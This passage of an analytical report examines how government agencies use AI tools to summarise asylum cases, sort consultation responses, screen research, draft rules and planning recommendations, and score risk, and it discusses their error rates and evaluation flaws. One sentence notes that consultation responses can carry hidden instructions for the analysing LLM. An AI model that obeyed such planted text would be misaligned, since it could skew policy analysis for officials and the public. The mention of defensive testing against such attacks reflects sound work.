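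Neither figure is directly comparable with the 9% from the pilot, because the test had changed. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or had information missing. After the rollout, a summary failed if the specialists thought it was not useful for getting an overview of the case, or if they gave it 2 or less for factual consistency. The marking form also includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth notes that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. So the new test might pass a summary that the pilot would have withdrawn for an omission, and it might fail one that was accurate but unhelpful. The figures therefore don't show that ACS got worse, but about one summary in seven still failed in the two reviews. The test used in those reviews is lenient on omissions, which are the fault caseworkers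 are least likely to notice.

The 0.3% figure is less certain because the Home Office has not said how many summaries it produced. It assumes about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month. If caseworkers used ACS in only a third of those cases, the share would be nearer 1%. Either way, almost every summary now reaches a caseworker without the check that every summary had in the pilot.

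APS now has no such check. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing APS. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The Home Office's main answer is that the summary does not replace the evidence. Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. Staff can also report errors to a dedicated inbox. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office responded to a later Open Rights Group report by adding that trained specialists make the decisions, and that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results.

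If every caseworker reads the full transcript, an omission in the summary should do little harm. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. I think this goes slightly too far, since a caseworker who already knows the outline can read faster without skipping anything. But we can't tell from the pilot's time logs whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages. The inbox doesn't settle this either, because the seven reports it received about ACS in four months could mean that there were few errors, that caseworkers didn't notice them, or that they didn't bother to report them.

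### Older models and newer ones

Both Home Office tools use GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, and much stronger models are now available. The error rates above reflect the tools caseworkers have been given, so they are a poor guide to what an agency could build today.

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, tested an even older model, Meta's Llama 2, on summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors compared its summaries with ones by the commission's staff, without being told which were which. The staff's summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%. The trial used five documents and a model first released in 2023, so the result is now of historical interest, though opponents of AI summaries still cite it.

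Evidence from 2026 suggests newer models make fewer outright errors but still leave things out. Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the errors had gone but the chatbots still omitted information. The test was informal and covered a different subject, so it does not give a rate of errors or omissions for case files.

These tools can also be inconsistent. In the 2026 tests of Extract, the quality of some drafts varied from run to run, and in the 2026 experiment with retrieved past cases, the models' approval rates varied with the cases they received. Neither study tested summaries of interviews, but both suggest that one good output does not show that a tool is reliable.

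An agency can check whether summaries are stable by running the same transcript several times and comparing the results, but this will not reveal a fact that the model omits every time. To find such omissions, a specialist would have to list the important facts in a transcript before seeing the summary, then calculate the summary's recall, which is the share of those facts it reports correctly. If it correctly reports 18 facts out of 20, its recall is 90%. The specialist should also record which two are missing, because omitting the date of a journey is much less serious than omitting the beating that caused it.

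## Sorting public comments and research evidence for policy decisions

An official working on a policy may have to read short comments from thousands of people. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Officials usually read some of the answers to each question and list the recurring points, called themes. They then go through all the answers, mark which themes each one raises, and use the number of times each theme came up to advise on the policy.

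Several public bodies now use LLMs for this work. The Incubator for AI has a tool called Consult and has published its AI component as an open-source package, ThemeFinder. The UK's Department for Transport has its own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), and some English planning authorities have tested a tool called PlanAI. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of three LLMs with three New Zealand ministries.

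### From comments to themes

Suppose a council asks residents about closing a street to cars. One resident writes that the closure would make it hard to get her father, who uses a wheelchair, to his clinic, and that the shops would lose trade.

The LLM first proposes a list of themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that CAT gives the model the responses in batches, several times in different random orders, because a response's position can affect the result. CAT then uses further LLM calls to merge the overlapping themes. For our street, the list might include "access for disabled people", "access to healthcare" and "loss of trade".

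Officials then edit the list, and their edits determine what the final count can show. If the council merges the two access themes, the count will no longer show how many people worried about getting to medical appointments. In Consult's first live use, a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic. They found the editing slow and demanding, and said later rounds were as hard as the first. In hindsight, they thought they should have changed less.

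Next, the LLM goes through the responses one at a time and assigns each one themes from the edited list. CAT does this several times and keeps a theme for a response only if most of the runs assigned it.

Finally, officials can check the assignments. In Scotland, six reviewers went through the responses and corrected the themes, taking a median of 23 seconds per response. The Department for Transport makes this check optional and prefers its staff to spend their time comparing the list of themes with a random sample of responses.

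The list matters because the LLM can't assign a theme that isn't on it. Consult could label a Scottish response "Other", but it did so only 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or were given to generally negative comments, but others marked real points that the list lacked. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they thought the person had given a reason.

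### How closely the tools agree with people

Evaluations of these tools usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the tool assigns "access for disabled people" and "loss of trade" to the resident's comment, and a reviewer adds "access to healthcare". Both the tool's themes are right, so its precision is 1. It finds two of the three themes, so its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. For another comment, the tool assigns "noise" and "air quality", and the reviewer removes "noise". Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The evaluations average the scores of all the responses, which here gives an F1 of 0.73.

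F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool cannot get a good score by assigning every theme. If it assigned all 16 themes on a list when only two applied, its recall would be 1 but its F1 would be 0.22.

| Evaluation | How people labelled the responses | F1 of tool against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Corrected Consult's labels | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Corrected Consult's labels | 0.82 |
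| CAT, "blind" tests | Labelled from scratch | 0.75 |
| CAT, live pilots | Corrected CAT's labels | 0.93 |

CAT scored much higher when people started from its labels. Some of this difference probably comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the two tests used different consultations, so we can't tell how much anchoring contributed.

People also disagree about themes, so even a perfect tool would not get an F1 of 1. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) therefore compared Consult's agreement with human reviewers to the reviewers' agreement with each other. It used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, while the F1 between two reviewers was 0.710. The incubator concluded that Consult is at least as good as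 a human process.

However, the design of this test favours Consult, because both reviewers started from Consult's labels. Suppose each reviewer changes the labels on 20% of responses, independently and never in the same way. Each would then agree with Consult on 80% of responses, but they would agree with each other on only 64%, even if every change was right.

A similar problem affects a figure from the Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector, for which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses. The government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two answers is easier than matching one. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and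 show a smaller gap. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

CAT's blind tests avoid the anchoring problem. The Department for Transport measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Across the questions it could compare, nearly all of them from the blind tests, CAT's kappa with people was 0.56 and people's kappa with each other was 0.52. Most of those people were crowd workers recruited online. On one question, two researchers separately labelled the same 50 responses, and their kappa with each other was 0.77, compared with 0.60 for CAT. So the tools seem to label responses about as consistently as crowd workers do, but careful researchers may do better.

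The blind tests also checked the first step, proposing themes. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified, a recall of 75%. Its recall was 90% in live use, but officials had started from CAT's own list. Errors at this step carry over to the next one. The Department for Transport cites an experiment in which Francis and colleagues (2024) had an LLM both propose the themes and assign them. Its F1 score was at most 0.45 when compared with a dataset people had produced themselves.

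The incubator argues that small labelling errors matter little, because policy officials mainly need to know which themes were most common. In Scotland, the average theme moved by about one place in the ranking after reviewers corrected the labels. But on four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places. On another question, Consult's top two themes had 318 and 277 mentions, and the corrections changed these to 250 and 329, so the second theme became the first.

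As of September 2026, Consult was still being tested on a small number of live consultations. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 as the planned date for a wider rollout. The Department for Transport rolled out its tool earlier, as Horton (2026) reported in April in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*.

### Getting the comments ready

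PlanAI was developed for consultations on local plans, which set out where a council will allow building. In the first trial, the tool summarised three consultations on planning guidance in 16 minutes, a task that took 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Five more planning authorities then tried it and reported efficiency gains of around 90%.

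These figures cover only one part of the work. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that some of the authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and run the tool repeatedly until the output was usable. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some early reports did not show which issues had drawn many comments and which only a few.

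Greater Cambridge, where PlanAI was first tested, also let people opt out of AI summaries. Around 5% did so in its latest local plan consultation, and staff analysed their responses by hand. Respondents can also see a summary of their comment and change it before submitting, which gives them a chance to catch omissions.

### What a count of themes leaves out

When the incubator tested the rankings on the disability benefits consultation, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because a small change in the count of a rare theme can move it misleadingly far in the ranking. It also expected rare themes to affect the overall interpretation less than common ones. Excluding them makes sense for finding out which views are common, but officials also consult to find flaws they have missed in a proposal, and a single response may be enough to reveal one.

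Suppose a transport ministry proposes requiring a new sensor for train brakes and gets 5,000 responses. In 1,500 of them, people say the sensor costs too much, which the ministry already knew. One engineer points out that it fails below −20°C. The engineer's response may be the only one that should change the rule, but an LLM sorting the responses into themes could merge it into "safety concerns". An official could also delete it from the list of themes as too specific, and even if it stays, it will be at the bottom when the themes are ranked by number of responses.

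The Department for Transport tried to address this by having CAT look for "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. In the live pilots, CAT had already found 90% of the golden insights on the officials' final lists. This doesn't show how many it missed, because officials usually read only a sample of the responses. In the department's own example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, officials should start by reading 120. They would then have a 99.8% chance of seeing any given theme that appears in 5% of responses:

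1 − 0.95^120 = 0.998

Their chance of seeing the engineer's response would be 120 in 5,000, or 2.4%. A consultation on driving tests had about 25,600 responses per question. Officials added no golden insights to the ones CAT had found, but that may only be because any others were not in their sample.

A count also doesn't measure how good the arguments are. A one-line complaint about delays and a detailed traffic study that predicts delays each add one to the same theme. MHCLG notes that PlanAI does not weight views, which the project team regards as a strength. That is reasonable for a summary, but someone still has to judge the arguments. For the water review, the team also read the responses from stakeholders in detail. This helps if officials know in advance who is likely to say something important, but they may still overlook an expert who responds as a private citizen.

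A count also doesn't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport's guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages. CAT gives a confidence interval for how common each theme is, but the interval covers only sampling variation, not labelling errors or the effect of who chose to respond.

Some designs make the results easier to check. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links every topic it finds to an exact quotation. The system produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations from 4,322 submissions about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. The quotations let an official quickly spot a wrong label, but not a missing one. There may be no purely technical way to choose between designs. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*,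 tried four ways of having models analyse 63 United Nations documents and concluded that people have to choose by weighing speed, cost, depth and oversight.

### AI-written submissions

Counts are also easy to manipulate. In October 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted on restricting vapes and received 118,756 responses. It removed 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, which describes a study by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath. All but two of the fraudulent responses chose the same option, opposing restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If the department had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming everyone answered that question.

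The researchers could not establish who was behind the campaign. Black (2026) notes in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* that the department said its controls had worked. But this campaign was fairly easy to detect, because many responses came from a few internet addresses and had the same wording. Press reports attribute it to AI bots, though a simple script could have produced the repeated text. A current LLM could word every response differently, and the researchers warn that bodies with fewer resources may be unable to screen out such campaigns.

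Software that detects AI-written text solves only part of the problem. The company behind one detector, Pangram, puts its false positive rate at one in 24,000, and researchers at the University of Chicago found an error rate near zero on longer text, according to The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*. But consultation responses are often short, averaging 28 words in the driving test consultation. More importantly, an AI-written response can come from a real person. The Economist estimates that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, and members of the public may want the same help. If officials rejected all AI-written text, they would exclude people who used AI because they find it hard to write in English. Checking identities would be a more direct way to confirm that responses come from real people, though it could deter some people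 from responding.

A flood of responses does less damage if officials are looking for good arguments, since rewording an argument a thousand times doesn't make it stronger. Officials still have to find the other arguments among the repeats, and an LLM could help with that. Using an LLM also creates a new risk, because a response can contain hidden instructions for it. The Department for Transport was testing CAT against such attacks when it published its evaluation.

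### Finding the relevant studies

Policy officials also need research evidence, and a search of scientific databases can return thousands of studies. Reviewers normally set criteria for what counts as relevant, screen the titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the studies that remain. An AI tool can screen the abstracts against the criteria, or rank the studies so that reviewers read the most promising ones first and stop before reaching the end of the list.

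The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already uses machine learning to rank studies when it revises national air-quality standards, including the one for fine particles, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The EPA is also considering AI to screen studies for quality and to summarise and evaluate some of the studies that pesticide companies must submit. One regional office is piloting AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies, and the agency is preparing a tool to pick out "substantive material" in comments. The EPA does not class the regional pilot as high-impact, because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The article concludes that the EPA's use of AI lags well behind its plans.

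Recall, the share of relevant studies that the tool passes to reviewers, is the most important measure for screening because a study the tool rejects may never get another look. Suppose a search returns 10,000 studies, of which 200 are relevant. If the tool passes 1,000 to the reviewers, including 190 of the relevant ones, its recall is 95%. Recall is hard to measure. The National Law Review article gives no recall figure for the EPA's ranking tool.

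But the agency doesn't know that there are 200 relevant studies, because finding out would mean screening everything by hand. It could check a random sample of the 9,000 rejected studies. If it checks 300, there is a 71% chance that it will find none of the 10 missed studies. Finding none in 300 would still be consistent with about 1% of the rejected studies being relevant, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 90 missed studies and a recall of only 68%. A sample with no missed studies may therefore be weak evidence of high recall unless the sample is very large. The agency could also test the tool on an old review that people had screened in full, but the tool might do worse on a new subject.

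Even high recall may not be enough, because the missed studies may not be typical. A tool trained on the studies that earlier reviews included may give a low rank to a study that uses an unusual method or reports a new kind of harm.

### From evidence to a draft rule

In the United States, the Department of Transportation plans to go further and use AI to draft the rules themselves, with its own version of Google's Gemini. The rules would cover subjects such as aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. The department showed staff the plan in December 2025, according to ProPublica's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which drew on agency records and interviews with six staff members.

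The main reason given is speed. Complex rules can take months or years to write, and the department wants to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. "We're flooding the zone." One staff member recalled the presenter at the December demonstration saying that most of a rule's preamble is "word salad" that Gemini can write.

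The 200-page preamble to the fine particle standard lends this complaint some support, but the preamble is also where an agency explains its evidence and answers the public's comments. If an LLM summarises the comments, ranks the studies and then writes the preamble, the officials who sign the rule may have read very little of the original material.

In *Trump Department Responsible for Airline Safety Using AI to Write New Regulations*, Wilkins reports that the department's former chief AI officer compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, makes a more detailed case in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Ascher accepts that AI could greatly help regulators, but points out that LLMs can invent facts, go along with the assumptions in a prompt and misread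 long documents, and that courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. Ascher also argues that the law requires agencies themselves to consider the comments and the relevant factors, so proofreading an LLM's draft may not be enough. If officials have to verify all of the reasoning, they may save little time.

Much therefore depends on how the department uses the time it saves. A draft that takes 20 minutes leaves nearly all of the 30 days for checking. But if the department aims to produce many more rules with the same staff, they will have less time to check each one.

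When ProPublica published its report, the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Concern about such drafting grew over the year. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported worries that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions agencies had taken with AI's help, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026). In February, Ascher had called the legal arguments untested, and in August the former officials still described a court defeat only as a risk.

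## Ranking cases and drafting recommendations

Software that summarises a planning file might report that a neighbour objects to losing light. If it adds that the loss is acceptable and the council should grant permission, it has moved from analysing information to selecting a decision, in the terms of the four-stage model from the first section. Some tools do this openly, by drafting a recommendation for each case. Others rank a large number of cases so that staff know which to examine. These rankings are also recommendations, but about how much attention a case should get rather than how to decide it.

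### How PlanAssist drafts a planning report

PlanAssist, formerly called Augmented Planning Decisions, drafts recommendations on householder applications, which are requests to alter or extend a single home. These make up nearly 70% of the about 350,000 planning applications in England each year, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are developing the tool for MHCLG, using Google's Gemini models.

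*Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, by Google DeepMind executives Larter and Thacker (2026), describes most of the steps in the table below. The document check comes from *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, on the Spanish news site OKDiario. The last column shows an invented application for a two-storey rear extension.

| Step | What PlanAssist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
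| Documents | Checks that the applicant has supplied everything required | All the drawings are there |
| Constraints | Compares the site with recorded restrictions | A protected oak stands near the extension |
| Policies | Finds the relevant policies, cites them and makes a first assessment of compliance | The loss of light to the house next door is acceptable |
| Objections | Picks out the main points in letters from neighbours and others | The neighbour says her kitchen will be dark |
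| Draft report | Writes the reasoning, a proposed outcome and any conditions | Approve, if the builder fences off the oak's roots |

The officer can edit the draft before deciding, but the tool starts proposing judgements before it drafts the report. In this example, the tool judges at the third step whether a neighbour would lose too much light, which is not a matter of fact like whether a drawing is missing.

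Official descriptions differ on how much of this judgement the tool should take on. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) tells planners that officers will still balance the competing considerations. But the tender notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, listed "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning" among the processes the software should assist with, and asked for "reasoned, verifiable recommendations for decisions". An image published with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form stamped "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". An officer can still weigh the case afresh, but the form already shows the tool's recommendation.

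MHCLG also has a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". This is hard to reconcile with Larter and Thacker's account, in which the officer reviews every line the tool generates. Reading a report properly takes at least several minutes, and comparing it with the drawings takes longer. Either "processing" covers only the work before the review, or officers would eventually have to do the review in almost no time.

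A draft report can go wrong in all the ways a summary can, and a mistake at one step affects the later ones. If the council's digital map has the wrong boundary for a conservation area, perhaps because of an uncorrected error in Extract, PlanAssist could apply the wrong policies, even if it reasons about them correctly. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), by the British firm Urbanist Architecture, gives the example of an applicant who removes an upstairs window in revised drawings. If the tool keeps using the earlier drawings, it will assess overlooking from a window that is no longer part of the proposal. Geoff Keal, whose company runs the website where people submit planning applications, told Inside Housing that even sophisticated tools can do little with incomplete or inconsistent applications.

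### The trial in three councils

Companies bidding for the contract had two unpaid weeks to build a working prototype, and planners helped assess the results. Google Cloud won in February 2026. The award notice on Find a Tender values the contract at £6.9 million before VAT. Tests began in early May in Barnet, Camden and Dorset, according to the UK government's *Building better planning*. The three councils had volunteered, and MHCLG chose them because their areas and computer systems differ.

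The first results came out at the end of October. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that assessment time fell by up to 58%. OKDiario points out that the same post also gives 58% as the average, which is a different claim because "up to 58%" could describe the best of the three councils. Both claims cover the officer's work on the assessment, not the weeks an applicant waits. Google DeepMind also reported that officers had approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes.

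Based on these results, the government is adding 12 councils, including Bristol, Newcastle, Westminster and mostly rural Cumberland. That brings the total to 15, two more than the maximum it had planned in June. The new councils will join in three groups during a 12-month phase that uses live applications. If that phase goes well, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027. Councils will not have to use it, and a qualified officer must review and approve every assessment.

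The October announcements omit most of what a reader needs to judge the results. OKDiario notes that they don't give the number of applications, how the time saved was measured or the number of errors, and that nobody has published an independent evaluation. The tender had set targets for reducing the time, but these don't show how much time was saved. For Extract, by contrast, the Incubator for AI published the number of test documents, the definition of a good draft and a range of uncertainty.

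A larger number of applications gives a more precise estimate of how often officers approve reports unchanged. If they approved 14 of 20 reports unchanged, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 48% to 85%. If they approved 700 of 1,000, it would run from 67% to 73%.

### What approval without changes can mean

Even with a large sample, the 70% would not tell us how good the drafts are. Officers approve a report unchanged if it is sound, but also if it has a fault that they miss. If we assume for simplicity that officers never alter a sound draft, then:

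share changed = share of drafts with a fault × share of faulty drafts that officers catch

Suppose officers changed exactly 30% of the drafts. Here are some of the combinations that would produce this result:

| Faulty drafts that officers catch | Drafts that are sound | Faulty drafts approved unchanged, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 75% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
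| 30% | 0% | 70% |

The last row is far-fetched but consistent with the 70% figure. The actual situation could also be better than the first row suggests, because officers alter sound drafts too, for example to match their council's usual wording.

The most direct way to tell these cases apart is for the ministry to plant known faults in some drafts, such as a missing tree order or an outdated drawing, and count how many of them officers correct. It would have to do this on test cases, or remove any remaining faults before the council issued a decision. Alternatively, a second officer could assess a sample of applications from the original files without seeing the drafts. If the two officers reached different outcomes much more often than two officers working without the tool, the draft would probably be influencing the first one.

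Records of how officers used the tool would help too, including how long they spent on each report and whether they opened the sources. The ministry would need to separate minor edits, such as a corrected comma, from reversed recommendations, since both count as changes. Some of this information may already exist, since Larter and Thacker say the prototype records its work at every step. A similar planning tool in Leeds logs what it supplied and what the officer kept, according to Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core*. Such a log shows whether an officer accepted a recommendation, but not whether accepting it was the right decision.

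Appeals are a poor substitute for these tests. In England, an applicant can appeal against a refusal, but a neighbour has no right of appeal against an approval and can only challenge its legality in court. If the tool recommended approval too often, appeals would reveal few of its mistakes.

Overall agreement is also a poor guide if most applications deserve approval, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor guide when contraband is rare. The ministry should therefore report results separately for approvals and refusals.

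### How a risk score works

PlanAssist also triages applications, sorting them by priority or route before anyone examines them fully. Tax, benefit and border agencies often triage with a risk score, an estimate of the chance that something is wrong with a file. Like other classifiers, the model that produces the score learns from past cases how much weight to give each feature, such as the applicant's savings or number of recent addresses. Each past case has a label, which is its recorded outcome, such as "error found" or "no error found".

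In a simple model, the score is a sum that a formula turns into a probability:

total = starting value + the weights of the features that apply

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)

In an invented benefits model, every applicant starts at −4, which corresponds to a 1.8% probability of wrongdoing. Savings close to the legal limit add 1, and several addresses in the past year add 0.8. An applicant with both has a total of −2.2 and a probability of 10%. If the agency investigates everyone above 8%, it will investigate this applicant, although nine out of ten people with the same score have done nothing wrong. It will not investigate an applicant who has had several addresses but whose savings are well below the limit, because that applicant's probability is 3.9%.

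The agency chooses the threshold, often according to how many cases its staff can handle. If they can investigate 500 files a month, the threshold is the 500th-highest score. Whether a particular person is investigated then depends partly on who else applied that month and how many investigators were available.

Labels are a weak point because they record what officials found, and officials find problems only where they look. For example, two districts might each have 5,000 files, 2% of which have a problem. Investigators pick files at random, opening 1,000 in the first district and finding 20 problems, and opening 100 in the second and finding two. If the training data count every unopened file as clean, the first district appears to have ten times as many problems as the second. Officials relying on a model trained on these data would send even more investigators there. Using only the opened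 files avoids this mistake, but officials usually open files they already find suspicious, so those files are not typical.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When real problems are rare, even a model that detects most of them will produce mainly false alarms. Suppose an agency has 10,000 files, and 2% of them, or 200, have a real problem. The model flags 80% of these, which is 160 files. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 files:

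precision = 160 ÷ (160 + 980) = 14%

So about six out of seven flagged files have nothing wrong with them. The model is still useful to the agency, because 1,140 files chosen at random would contain only about 23 real problems, and the flagged files contain about seven times as many. Investigators tend to focus on that improvement, while applicants tend to focus on the high chance that a flag is unfounded.

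Moving the threshold changes the balance. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates for the same 10,000 files.

| Threshold | Real problems flagged | Clean files flagged | Share of flags that are right | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 1,960 | 8% | 20 |
| Middle | 160 | 980 | 14% | 40 |
| High | 100 | 196 | 34% | 100 |

The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss a problem compared with investigating someone needlessly. An agency cannot determine this from the data. It is a policy choice, although the agency may treat it as a technical setting.

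An official who reviews flagged cases also needs to know this precision. Someone who has heard that the model "detects 80% of problems" may think a flagged file has an 80% chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 14%.

### What happens to the cases on either side

For the 8,860 unflagged files in the middle row, triage may be the last time anyone considers whether something is wrong. Agencies often describe triage as a preliminary step, since an official still examines the flagged files, but the 40 problems missed in the unflagged files stay hidden. If these files enter the next round of training as clean, the model will learn to miss similar problems. An agency can guard against this by also investigating a random sample of unflagged files. As with rejected studies, the sample would have to be large, because 500 files would contain only about two of the missed problems.

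Being flagged burdens applicants even if the investigation finds nothing. They may have to find old bank statements, attend an interview or let an inspector into their home, and may have to wait longer for money they need for rent. If each investigation took five hours of an applicant's time, the 980 people wrongly flagged would spend 4,900 hours proving that nothing was wrong. Evaluations of efficiency tend to leave out this time because the agency doesn't pay for it.

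In practice, the effects of a risk score depend heavily on what the agency does to the people the score flags, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. A later section discusses whether a risk score can itself count as a decision in law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to pick out childcare allowance applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model gave each application a score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

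In this arrangement, a human official reviewed flagged applications without knowing why they had been flagged. The official had to search each file for a fault and couldn't check whether the reason for the flag was sound, or whether it was anything more than the applicant's nationality.

The tax authority could stop parents' allowance while it investigated, and it could reclaim the whole allowance over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model.

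The model was only one cause of this. The demands for full repayment came from the authority's strict reading of the law, and investigators also pursued groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency. With a milder repayment policy, a biased score would have led to unfair and unpleasant reviews, but probably not to financial ruin. The strict policy would have hurt many families even without a model, but the model helped determine which families it reached.

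### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun in *MIT Technology Review*, describes Amsterdam's attempt to build a risk model that would avoid these failures. The tool, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to choose them better than its caseworkers did.

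The designers used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided features, such as postcodes, that could stand in for them. They trained the model on data from about 3,400 past investigations.

The city then compared the model's errors across groups and found that applicants with a non-Western nationality were more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the model had no information about nationality. Other features can carry much of the information that nationality would. For instance, someone who arrived in the country recently may have had more addresses. Past investigators may also have looked harder at some groups. To correct this, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training,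 and the difference between nationalities in their tests largely disappeared.

Fairness tests like this one require a choice between measures that can conflict. Suppose two groups each have 5,000 applicants, with real problems in 1% of one and 3% of the other, and a model flags 80% of the real problems and 10% of the clean files in both. The model treats the groups equally by that standard, but only 7% of its flags are right in the first group (40 out of 535), compared with 20% in the second (120 out of 605). A flagged person in the first group is therefore more likely to have been flagged wrongly. Making the flags equally accurate, while still catching the same share of real problems in both groups, would mean flagging clean applicants at different rates. No adjustment can make an imperfect model equal on all these measures while the underlying rates differ.

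In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The bias against people with non-Western nationalities did not return, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at identifying who deserved investigation. With so few applications, the number of wrong flags in each group must have been small, so chance may explain part of the new bias. The adjusted weights may also have fit the past investigations better than the new applications.

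Even if Smart Check had been perfectly fair, the city would have had little reason to use it, because it did no better than the caseworkers it was meant to help. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about 500,000 euros. It left the choice of which applications to investigate to its caseworkers, whose earlier choices had supplied the training data for the first, biased version.

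## Whether faster information-gathering makes decisions faster

PlanAssist's developers report that it cuts the time officers spend on an assessment by up to 58%, but an applicant mainly wants to know when the council will decide. Announcements about AI often fail to distinguish between the minutes saved on a task, the total staff hours a case takes, and the time a citizen waits for a decision. A tool can make a task much faster and barely shorten the wait.

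### An eight-week application

Suppose a planning application takes eight weeks, or 40 working days (these figures are invented). The council has to consult neighbours and bodies such as the highways authority, known as consultees.

| Stage | Working days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the council to register the application | 5 |
| Waiting for neighbours and consultees to reply | 15 |
| Waiting for an officer to be free | 10 |
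| Officer assesses the application and writes the report | 2 |
| Waiting for revised drawings from the applicant | 5 |
| Waiting for a manager to sign | 3 |

If a tool speeds up one task and everything else stays the same, then:

new elapsed time = old time × (1 − p × s)

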